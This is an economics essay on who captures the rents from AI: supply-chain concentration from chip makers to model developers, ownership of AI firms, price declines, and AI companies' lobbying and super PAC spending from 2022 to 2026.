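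A domestic monopoly at least leaves the profit where a government can tax it, but at first there may not be much to tax. Jackson and Kanik show why in their model of July 2026. Suppose AI has just become 10% cheaper than workers and does a tenth of the work. Even if the supplier keeps all of the saving, its profit is only about 1% of the old wage bill. Yet every worker who could be replaced now has to compete with AI on price, including the nine tenths who still have their old jobs. In one simulation, the monopolist's entire profit would not cover those workers' losses until AI was nearly six times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Until then, to cover the losses, the government would also have to tax the engineers and others whose pay AI has raised. With such taxes in place, all the workers in the model do better under competition than under monopoly, because the economy produces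 more.

In Wossnig's simulation, from June 2026, the AI rent ranges from about an eighth of national output to nearly half. Almost all of this range comes from two assumptions: the share the owner takes of everything that AI and office workers produce together, and how much of the economy that work makes up. The rent is about an eighth of output when the owner takes a quarter and the work makes up about half of the economy.

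If AI becomes essential and customers have few alternatives, its owner could raise its cut. When Wossnig models this, the rent reaches about a quarter of output, which implies a cut of roughly one half. Alternatively, companies built around AI may replace whole firms instead of selling them a tool. If that raises AI's part of the economy to about 80% and the cut stays at a quarter, the rent is a fifth of output. Multiplying the higher cut by the larger part of the economy gives a rent of 40% of output, while the simulation with both changes gives closer to half.

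In Wossnig's model, a foreign owner who spends all of this money on shares in the country that pays it ends up owning about 70% of that country's capital in the case with the smallest rent, and almost all of it in the case with the largest. Measured inequality inside the country falls because the owner's growing wealth is held by someone living abroad. If the owner instead takes the money home as goods, the owner ends up with none of the country's capital, but the country's output is about a quarter lower than if the money had stayed.

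These figures are not forecasts. Wossnig describes the owner's cut as illustrative and based it partly on De Loecker and colleagues' estimates of markups, which probably overstate how far market power has risen. Strong competition between AI companies would shrink the rent in all four cases. But the simulation shows that the rent could double or quadruple without any further advance in what AI can do, if customers had fewer alternatives or AI firms took over their customers' business.

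### Losing the power to strike

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, landlords compensate workers only if a government makes them. Governments have often made concessions because they needed workers or feared them, as the British Parliament did with the Reform Act of 1832. Machines that replace workers could weaken both motives.

A strike works if the employer loses more by closing than by giving in. If strikers want a raise that would cost a firm $50,000 a day, and closing would cost it $200,000 a day, the firm is better off granting the raise. But if it could bring in machines that cost $20,000 a day more than its present workforce, it would not offer a raise costing more than $20,000 a day. As machines get cheaper, the largest raise that workers can win falls to zero.

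*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to governments. It argues that states have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight wars, and that this dependence has done at least as much as elections to make states serve ordinary people. For example, a country that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. If machines take over these tasks, elections may continue, but politicians would have less to lose by ignoring the results. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each company or ministry hands work to AI in response to competitors doing the same. Companies that profit from the change then spend some of the money on influencing policy.

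They are most convincing about the police and the army. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd depends on people who may have relatives in it, whereas machines would follow the order. Machines could also help a government find the organisers of a protest before it began. But this requires far more capable machines than those that replace office workers, and it would come later, if at all.

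In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument based on government budgets. Taxes on company profits brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. They expect this share to rise sharply as AI companies replace taxpaying workers, until governments resemble those of oil states such as Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. They argue that a government funded by a few companies gains nothing by educating people or keeping them healthy, and so will stop doing it.

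### How good is the comparison with oil states?

The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he accounted for differences such as income and religion. He also found evidence that oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and fund larger security forces.

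Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with oil differ from others in many ways unrelated to oil. The Gulf monarchies, for instance, were not democracies before anyone drilled there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. The countries did not become less democratic, and in some tests they became slightly more so.

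Ross and Jørgen Andersen (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that oil had no harmful effect on democracy before the 1970s, but afterwards made dictatorships less likely to become democracies. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but it shows only that oil helps existing autocrats stay in power. The comparison with AI would require evidence that oil destroys established democracies. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Nusrat Molla of Princeton University's Andlinger Center describes a consensus that strong institutions prevent the resource curse, but adds that resource wealth tends to weaken those institutions because governments no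 longer need to tax their citizens.

Oil states do not always neglect their people. *Position* (2026), which calls for a tax on AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This seems inconsistent with Oman's record, which Drago and Laine themselves quote from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and an autocrat ruled each country throughout. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

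Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers had more reason to fear revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion and used oil money to win people over, while the rulers of Equatorial Guinea faced no comparable movement. Neither government needed its people's taxes, so taxes can't explain the difference. This weakens Drago and Laine's argument about budgets but strengthens Kulveit and colleagues' argument about soldiers and police. If fear of revolt makes rulers generous, machines that could put down any revolt would be more dangerous to ordinary people than a change in who pays tax.

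The comparison with oil also fails because ownership differs. Oil has helped autocrats mostly where the state controlled it, while American AI companies belong to private shareholders, as the oil companies did before the 1970s. A government that relied on taxing AI companies would have to keep a few very large taxpayers content. That is closer to the fear that owners will write the law than to the fear of a state that depends on nobody.

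### Voters without jobs

Trammell and Patel accept that workers would lose their economic leverage but think democracy could survive without it. As long as democracy survives, they expect redistribution to become easier. Governments today hesitate to tax high earners because taxes might lead them to work less or start fewer companies. This would no longer matter if machines did the work and founded the companies. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than high pay, so they may be readier to tax it.

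Pensioners already provide some evidence for this view. Most produce little, cannot strike and cost the government a lot, yet American politicians have repeatedly backed away from cutting their pensions because pensioners vote. But working people, whose taxes fund pensions, support them partly because they expect to collect one. Also, no country has yet had a majority of voters whose work nobody needed.

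Trammell and Patel add that people whose labour nobody needs can still have power because they can cause damage. They suggest that societies could deliberately preserve some of this power, as people who no longer do physical work go to the gym to stay fit. They do not explain how a state would give its citizens enough power to be taken seriously without giving some of them enough to cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how it could.

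Even if voters keep their power, they may find it hard to tax the owners' wealth, because capital can move abroad and full automation would help it move faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, the country with the lower tax has twice as much of it as the other after around a decade. If robots that build robots earn 100% a year, this takes no more than a year, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a tax reform.

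## 2022–2026: who earns the profits from AI and who owns them

Full automation is still hypothetical, but AI has already produced some of the largest profits any company has reported. Most of those profits have gone to firms that make chips or rent out computing power. Companies that specialise in building AI models have mostly lost money, and competition between them has made AI much cheaper to use.

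### Where $100 goes

Suppose a software company pays $100 for an AI coding assistant. The seller usually rents a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer rents computing power, or compute, from a cloud company such as Amazon, which fills its data centres with chips from suppliers such as Nvidia. Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them.

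Suppose the seller passes $70 to the developer, and the developer's costs are like Anthropic's. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion. *Our latest work*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of that on compute and infrastructure. In those proportions, about $41 of the $70 goes on compute and infrastructure. If half of that pays for Nvidia's chips, Nvidia receives about $21, keeps $14 as operating profit (profit before interest and tax) and pays $5 to its own suppliers. The developer loses $2. The $70 and the half are invented, but the other proportions are real.

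Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares competition at each stage with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. Ten equal firms give a score of 1,000 and a monopoly gives 10,000. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In the table, the figures for Anthropic and Nvidia cover their latest reported quarter, and the others come from companies' full-year 2025 results.

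| Layer | Main suppliers | Index | Revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Hundreds | – | Rarely published | Rarely published |
| Models | About a dozen | 1,150 | Anthropic: $17.0bn | –$0.6bn |
| Cloud | Three with 63% | 1,410 | Amazon: $128.7bn | $45.6bn |
| AI chip design | One with 86% | Over 7,000 | Nvidia: $115.8bn | $77.5bn |
| Fast memory | Three | 4,174 | SK Hynix: 97tn won | 47tn won |
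| Chip manufacture | TSMC, with 90% of advanced packaging | 8,100 | TSMC: $122bn | $62bn |
| Chip-printing machines | ASML alone | 10,000 | ASML: €32.7bn | €11bn |

Almost anyone can start an application firm, but it is hard to keep customers when the developer that supplies the model also sells a rival product. A new model developer needs billions of dollars' worth of compute and some of the few people who know how to use it. Cloud companies need data centres and electricity, and a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid. Nvidia's rivals have to match software that programmers have used since 2007, and then find a factory with the capacity to make their chips.

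The index for models probably understates concentration. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily between models, so it covers the people most willing to switch. It also measures usage rather than spending, and cheap Chinese models accounted for about two thirds of OpenRouter's usage in July 2026.

A high score does not guarantee a high profit either. ASML has no competitor in the most advanced machines, yet it keeps about 35 cents of each dollar of sales, while Nvidia keeps 67. One likely reason is that ASML sells to a handful of huge chip makers and has to bargain with them. Three of them helped pay for its research in exchange for shares.

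### How much of Nvidia's profit is rent?

Nvidia earned a net profit of $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026. Its sales were about four times the direct cost of what it sold. At that rate, it would earn $261 billion a year. If investors required a return of 15% a year, that profit would be a normal return on an investment of $1.7 trillion, far more than Nvidia has ever spent on research and equipment.

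Part of the profit is a reward for risk. Nvidia spent years developing chips and software for AI before there was much of a market, and many other chip firms failed. SK Hynix, the South Korean company that leads in making the fast memory that AI chips need, had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023 and a profit of 47 trillion two years later. Nvidia has also promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That is six quarters' profit at the current rate, and Nvidia would have to honour the contracts even if demand collapsed.

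But a reward for risk only has to be as large as investors required before they invested. At the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the stock market valued Nvidia at about $360 billion. Investors were willing to own it at that price, and it now earns that much in under a year and a half. Counting the firms that failed would shrink the excess over what investors required, but would hardly remove it.

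The better argument for patience is that the rent may be temporary. When demand for chips jumps, prices rise until some buyers drop out, because new factories take years to build. The high profits then fund new capacity, which eventually brings those profits to an end. There are a few signs of this. Nvidia expects its gross margin (the share of sales left after direct costs) to slip from 74.8% to 71–72% next quarter. More than half of its data-centre revenue comes from giant cloud companies, several of which are designing their own chips. According to Epoch AI, shipments of Google's chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. So far none of this has visibly hurt Nvidia, whose revenue rose 20% in a single quarter.

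While the shortage lasts, chip and cloud companies can take income that developers would otherwise keep. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, it spent $5 billion on compute rented at short notice and lost $567 million. As Akimitsu points out, the price of an input affects a buyer in proportion to that input's share of the buyer's costs. China produces 99% of the world's raw gallium, but a chip contains so little that doubling the price would barely matter, although losing the supply would. Compute makes up more than half of Anthropic's costs, so a 10% increase in the price of compute would add about $1 billion a quarter.

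Cloud companies are buying chips well ahead of what AI customers spend. Nvidia's data-centre sales of $107.6 billion in one quarter were more than six times Anthropic's entire revenue. The cloud companies pay for the chips with profits from advertising and online shopping or with borrowed money, so much of Nvidia's rent is a transfer from their shareholders to Nvidia's. The public will pay for it only if AI customers eventually spend enough to cover the investment.

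The companies investing in AI may not be the ones that profit from it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the American telecommunications boom, when annual investment rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000 and fell back to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, and the public got cheap internet connections over the cables they had laid. AI chips become outdated much faster than cables, so a crash would leave less of lasting use. However, profitable companies are doing much of today's building, whereas heavily indebted newcomers did much of it in the 1990s.

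### What pulls developers together, and what keeps them competing

Korinek and Vipra argue that the rising cost of training new models could leave room for fewer developers, unless the market grows just as fast. Training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, and the same model can write code, plan holidays and give medical advice. Suppose customers pay developers, in total, $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer has to spend $20 billion a year on training. The market then has room for three developers. If training costs triple while the $60 billion only doubles, it has room for two.

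They could not say which would grow faster. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), while Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. That suggests room for more competitors. But Anthropic may be taking customers from other companies, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its growth has already slowed.

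Other forces also favour the leaders. People tend to stay with the chatbot they know. Developers learn from their users' conversations, though Korinek and Vipra think this adds little to quality. The most troubling mechanism they describe is a feedback loop in research, in which the developer with the best model uses it to build the next one sooner and pulls further ahead. This was fairly speculative in 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as Anthropic making that loop its core business plan and warning that it will lose to its rivals without it.

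AI mostly lacks network effects, the strongest force behind earlier technology monopolies, because a chatbot works just as well if nobody else uses it. Companies with enough money have also been able to enter the market quickly. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three best-rated models within 17 months of its founding, and by November 2024 sixteen developers had overtaken the model that led the field in early 2023. Users comparing answers from the top two developers preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. When products are this similar, competition can push companies to cut prices down to cost, which economists call Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought AI pricing was close to this.

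In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) goes further and treats concentration as built into a technology that improves mainly by using more compute. That describes chips and data centres well, but competition at the model stage has so far been more persistent than the theory implies.

Cloud companies could still end that competition by absorbing the developers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) lists capital as a layer of the industry, alongside hardware and models, and Amazon and Google each supply Anthropic with several of these layers. They are its largest investors and most important business partners, according to PitchBook (2026), and both also sell models that compete with Anthropic's. Such ties can lower prices by removing a markup between two stages, as when Google trains models on its own chips. They also let a cloud company withhold compute from a competitor. Nvidia is also expanding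 into other layers and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing free models.

### A thirteenfold fall in price

Competition and better technology have cut AI prices very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to correctly answer three quarters of a set of PhD-level science questions. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

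Other measurements vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and about threefold a year on a harder one. Test scores are also only a rough guide to the cost of real work, because somebody has to check the answers, and checking has not become thirteen times cheaper.

The economist Nils Lehr raised another objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, which is that AI companies have been losing money, so investors may be paying for part of the price cuts. Such subsidies surely account for some of the fall, but they can't explain much of a trend this steep. A developer that began selling at half its cost would halve its price only once. To produce a thirteenfold fall every year, the subsidy would have to keep growing at an impossible rate.

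Free models do a lot to keep prices down. Some developers, including Meta and many Chinese firms, publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford this because it earns its money from advertising, and that as a latecomer it could not have charged much anyway. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models of any kind. Developers can't charge much for abilities that people will soon get from a free model at home. Users still need a chip to run these models, so free models reduce developers' income but not Nvidia's.

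### Why the newest models still earn a premium

Developers can keep charging high prices for their newest models even as the price of any given level of ability collapses. Suppose last year's best model does work worth $60 to a customer, and competition has pushed its price down to $2. The customer gains $58 by using it. This year's best model does work worth $100, and only one developer has it. That developer can charge up to $42, because at that price the customer gains $58 from either model.

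A year later everyone can match that model, and its price falls 21-fold to $2. The customer now gains $98 from it. But the same developer has released a model that does work worth $150 and can charge up to $52 for it. Each year the customer is better off and the price of any given ability falls sharply, while the developer's premium grows.

Roodman and Bye found that the price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and that the rate is below fivefold a year about two years later. They suggest that developers briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up. Tabarrok (2026) adds in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leading developers are also cutting the cost of running models at any given level of ability, so open-weight models threaten them less than it might seem.

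The premium a leading developer can charge depends on the value of its lead of about a year. If AI improves slowly, a year-old free model is nearly as good, so the leader can charge little extra. The same lead is worth much more when AI improves faster. The developer also has to pay for next year's model out of this year's premium, and a company that skips a year loses the premium. Under the formula Nordhaus used to estimate that innovators keep 2.2% of the gains, an innovator that at first kept half of each gain but lost nine tenths of its advantage every year would end up with less than 5%.

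### What users gain

For *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up AI tools for a month. The average was $98, or about $97 billion a year across 82 million users. The main developers' revenue from American users in 2024 was about $7 billion, so on these figures users received 93% of the combined total. Stanford University's *AI Index* (2026) puts users' yearly gain at $172 billion by early 2026.

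These are the best estimates available, but they are probably too high, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and consumer surplus is defined by what they would pay. The estimates also leave out people who lose work to AI. Research that Marciniak cites found that freelance writers and artists got fewer jobs and earned less after chatbots and image generators appeared, and that a strong record did not protect them. Still, the estimates would have to be more than ten times too high for developers' revenue to match users' gains.

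Businesses that use AI report much smaller gains. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies said AI had had any effect on their operating profit, no more than in the previous survey. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and more than 80% said AI had changed neither productivity nor employment at their firms over the past three years.

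AI may not be saving these firms much yet, or competition may be forcing them to pass the savings on to their customers, as in the first row of the translation example. We can't tell which from a profit survey, though the answers about productivity favour the first explanation. Large firms seem to be doing better. Marciniak cites a study by Tania Babina and colleagues, which found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster, with the gains concentrated among firms that were already large.

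### Who owns the companies

Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter of its record profit. If Americans owned the whole company in the same proportions as they own shares in general, households in the richest tenth would have received about $1,800 each on average, and those in the poorer half less than $5, based on Federal Reserve figures. The richest 1% alone hold about half of all American-owned shares.

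Those figures leave out shares held through workplace pensions. Steven Rosenthal and Theo Burke estimated in *Who's Left to Tax?* (2020) that retirement accounts of all kinds held about 30% of American company shares, and foreigners about 40%. Pensions spread ownership less than this suggests, because well-paid people hold most of the money in them. Edward Wolff counted individual retirement accounts along with other holdings and found that the richest tenth still owned 84% of household share wealth in 2016.

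Traditional pensions, by contrast, promise a fixed income, so a retired teacher whose pension fund holds Nvidia shares gets the same cheque whether the shares' price doubles or halves. The gain or loss goes to the employer that has to keep the fund solvent, usually a state or city, and ultimately to taxpayers.

Founders can have power over a company without owning most of it. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia, owned about 3.5% of it in 2025. Anthropic's seven founders keep 50.1% of shareholder votes, according to a Register article that Tsai quotes, while a separate trust appoints most of the board. People who buy Anthropic's shares get a claim on its profits but very little say in what it does. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a charitable foundation owned about 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

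### Before and after Anthropic's share offering

For its first five years, only employees, investment funds, large companies and wealthy individuals could own shares in Anthropic directly. American law generally limits such private investments to people with an annual income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in wealth, excluding their home. The company was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025. By June 2026 it was valued at $965 billion, and Amazon's stake was worth perhaps $135 billion to $160 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Google owned about 14% of the company.

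The public could first buy shares in Anthropic on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 and that the price rose 17% on the first day. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the new shares were around 5% of it. Its value had risen 24-fold in the previous 20 months, and almost all of that gain went to existing shareholders. Ordinary savers had a small share of the gain indirectly, through funds that hold Amazon and Google.

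Early investors took much larger risks, and a price that has risen 24-fold can also fall. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that some staff had already reduced their risk by selling part of their shares privately. Public offerings open ownership to everyone only after a company has become expensive, so they do little to spread the early gains. They matter more if most of the growth is still to come.

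In the autumn of 2026 the owners lost some of what they had gained. The main index of American chip shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to the financial website 24/7 Wall St. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares dropped about 13% after its record results, and also mentions an accounting investigation and changes in the company's leadership. By the ownership figures above, the richest tenth bore about $87 of every $100 that American households lost directly. Nvidia was still earning more than ever, but the fall in share prices suggests that investors doubt the rents will last.

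### Do workers get a share?

A few thousand AI researchers certainly share in the gains from AI. Korinek and Vipra note that it takes years to learn how to build a leading model, so when demand for these researchers jumped, their pay had to rise. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. For about 4,000 employees, that comes to $6 billion, nearly half of the company's revenue. Much of this must be economic rent, because most of these people would have done similar work for far less.

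They receive it mainly as shares, so they are both highly paid workers and owners of capital, an overlap that *Homoploutia* describes. It also means that an AI company can look unprofitable while its staff grow rich. Other people who work on the same products lack this bargaining power. In 2023 Time reported that Kenyans who labelled disturbing text to make ChatGPT safer took home less than $2 an hour.

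Moggi warns against reading AI companies' enormous revenue per employee as a sign of how productive those employees are. Revenue per employee also depends on a company's prices and its control of the technology. Bargaining then determines how much of that revenue reaches the staff.

SK Hynix's staff won an unusually good deal in September 2025, when the company agreed with its unions to put 10% of each year's operating profit into bonuses for ten years and to drop a cap on individual bonuses. The company would pay 80% of each bonus at once and the rest over the next two years. The 2025 operating profit of 47 trillion won produced a bonus pool of 4.7 trillion won, or about 140 million won (nearly $100,000) for each of roughly 34,000 employees.

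Factory workers benefited as well as star engineers. They had leverage because SK Hynix was earning about 130 billion won a day, so even a short strike would have been very expensive. Workers lose this leverage once machines can replace them. The agreement leaves nine tenths of the profit with the company and covers SK Hynix's own employees, not those of its suppliers.

The deal quickly caused discontent at SK Hynix's larger neighbour and rival, Samsung, which capped its main profit bonus at half of a worker's annual salary. In October 2025 Samsung offered all staff shares tied to its future share price, but this did not end the discontent. One of its unions grew about tenfold in a few months and came to represent more than half of the workforce. The union demanded an end to the cap and 15% of operating profit, and in March 2026 Samsung's union members voted overwhelmingly to strike.

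Outside the industry, there is little sign that workers share in the gains from using AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, and only 3% to 7% of that gain showed up as higher pay.

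## 2023–2026: what AI companies spent on politics and what they got

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic together reported spending about $540,000 on lobbying the US government. AI companies and their investors have since spent far more on politics, in two ways that American law treats separately. They lobby lawmakers and officials, and must report what they spend. They also fund super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

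### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI's reported lobbying spending rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.8 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then $3.1 million over the same years, and the company spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

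The older technology companies were already spending much more on lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $19.3 million in 2023 and $26.3 million in 2025, more than any other company. Amazon spent $17.9 million in 2025. The second-quarter figures below come from Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Federal lobbying | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
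|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3m | $6.0m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1m | $3.6m |
| Microsoft | $9.4m | $2.7m |
| Nvidia | $4.9m | $1.3m |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | $2.0m |
| OpenAI | $3.0m | $1.2m |

With Amazon, these companies spent about $78 million in 2025, roughly a thousandth of Nvidia's operating profit in its latest quarter. Most of the recent growth comes from the AI specialists. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as usual in the first half of the year, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

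Much of this money had little to do with AI. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety and privacy, and companies don't have to divide their spending by subject. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* instead adds up what Washington lobbyists earned from AI-related work for all clients and gets almost $130 million for 2025.

The federal reports also omit lobbying of state governments, and a chief executive who occasionally phones the president doesn't count as a lobbyist. Trade associations file separately. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts $20 million in the first quarter of 2026 for eleven technology companies and their associations. The federal reports don't cover policy advertising either, such as the multimillion-dollar campaign for federal instead of state AI rules described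 in Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Nvidia had the most obvious success. Its lobbying rose sevenfold in 2025, and the White House reversed a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* treats this as a reward for spending. But nobody knows what the White House would have done without the lobbying, so the enormous return found by dividing Nvidia's extra sales by its lobbying bill would rest on the same mistake as the $220 figure for the 2004 tax holiday. By contrast, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, during the company's most expensive quarter of lobbying up to then.

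### Brussels

Technology companies spend about €151 million a year lobbying the European Union, according to a 2025 count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged officials not to classify general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves under the planned AI Act, and the final law doesn't classify them that way. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation, as the French developer Mistral wanted. They failed, and the Act requires developers of the most capable models to test for and reduce serious risks.

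Companies did better once the Act was law. In July 2025 more than forty European firms asked for a two-year pause. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and longer for AI built into products. Lobbying was one reason, and another was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late.

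### Who may regulate AI?

Congress left most AI regulation to the states, and California came close to enacting a strict law. Its legislature approved SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model to test whether it could cause a catastrophe and to keep the ability to shut it down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

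In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. The House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into that year's budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since several senators abandoned the ban only after a compromise collapsed the night before. But Republican governors and child-safety groups had also fought the ban, and this time the industry needed a new law, so its opponents had to win at only one stage.

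Supporters failed again in December 2025, when they tried to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the industry was still asking Congress for a single set of national rules at the time of the 2026 elections.

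New York also passed a law, the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. State legislator Alex Bores sponsored it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million. Opponents in both states got a weaker law but could not prevent one.

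### A model from the crypto industry

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, AI investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces its tactics and some of its staff to the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 the main crypto super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate committee overseeing the industry. Brown lost, and Fairshake claimed credit. The next year Congress passed, with many Democratic votes, a crypto law the industry wanted.

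*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes the super PAC strategy as building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who want strict rules and giving money to friendly ones in both parties. The punishment is meant to deter other politicians. Suppose a member of Congress has a 90% chance of re-election and thinks that sponsoring a strict AI bill carries a one-in-five risk of an advertising attack that would cut that to 70%. Sponsoring the bill then lowers her chance of re-election by four percentage points. If she expects the bill to fail anyway, she may drop it, and the super PAC gets the result it wanted without spending anything on her.

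The advertisements rarely mention the industry that pays for them. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One arm of Leading the Future told Utah voters that a Democrat had "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

Super PACs also back many candidates who are certain to win, which earns goodwill and makes their success rate look better. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counts 74 wins in 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was already the favourite and 10 wins in 18 competitive races.

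### The two AI networks

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It argues, as the industry generally does, that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Koltai finds that $125 million of its money came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

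The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. But the nonprofit has passed about $24 million to three super PACs, and outsiders can't check whose money that was because the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors. Even if it kept to Anthropic's condition, a large gift for policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Public First's super PACs also praised Trump's supporters to Republicans and his critics to Democrats.

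Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that two of Leading the Future's super PACs hid what they were buying by paying through shell companies. The Intercept put the payments to newly created Delaware companies at more than $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

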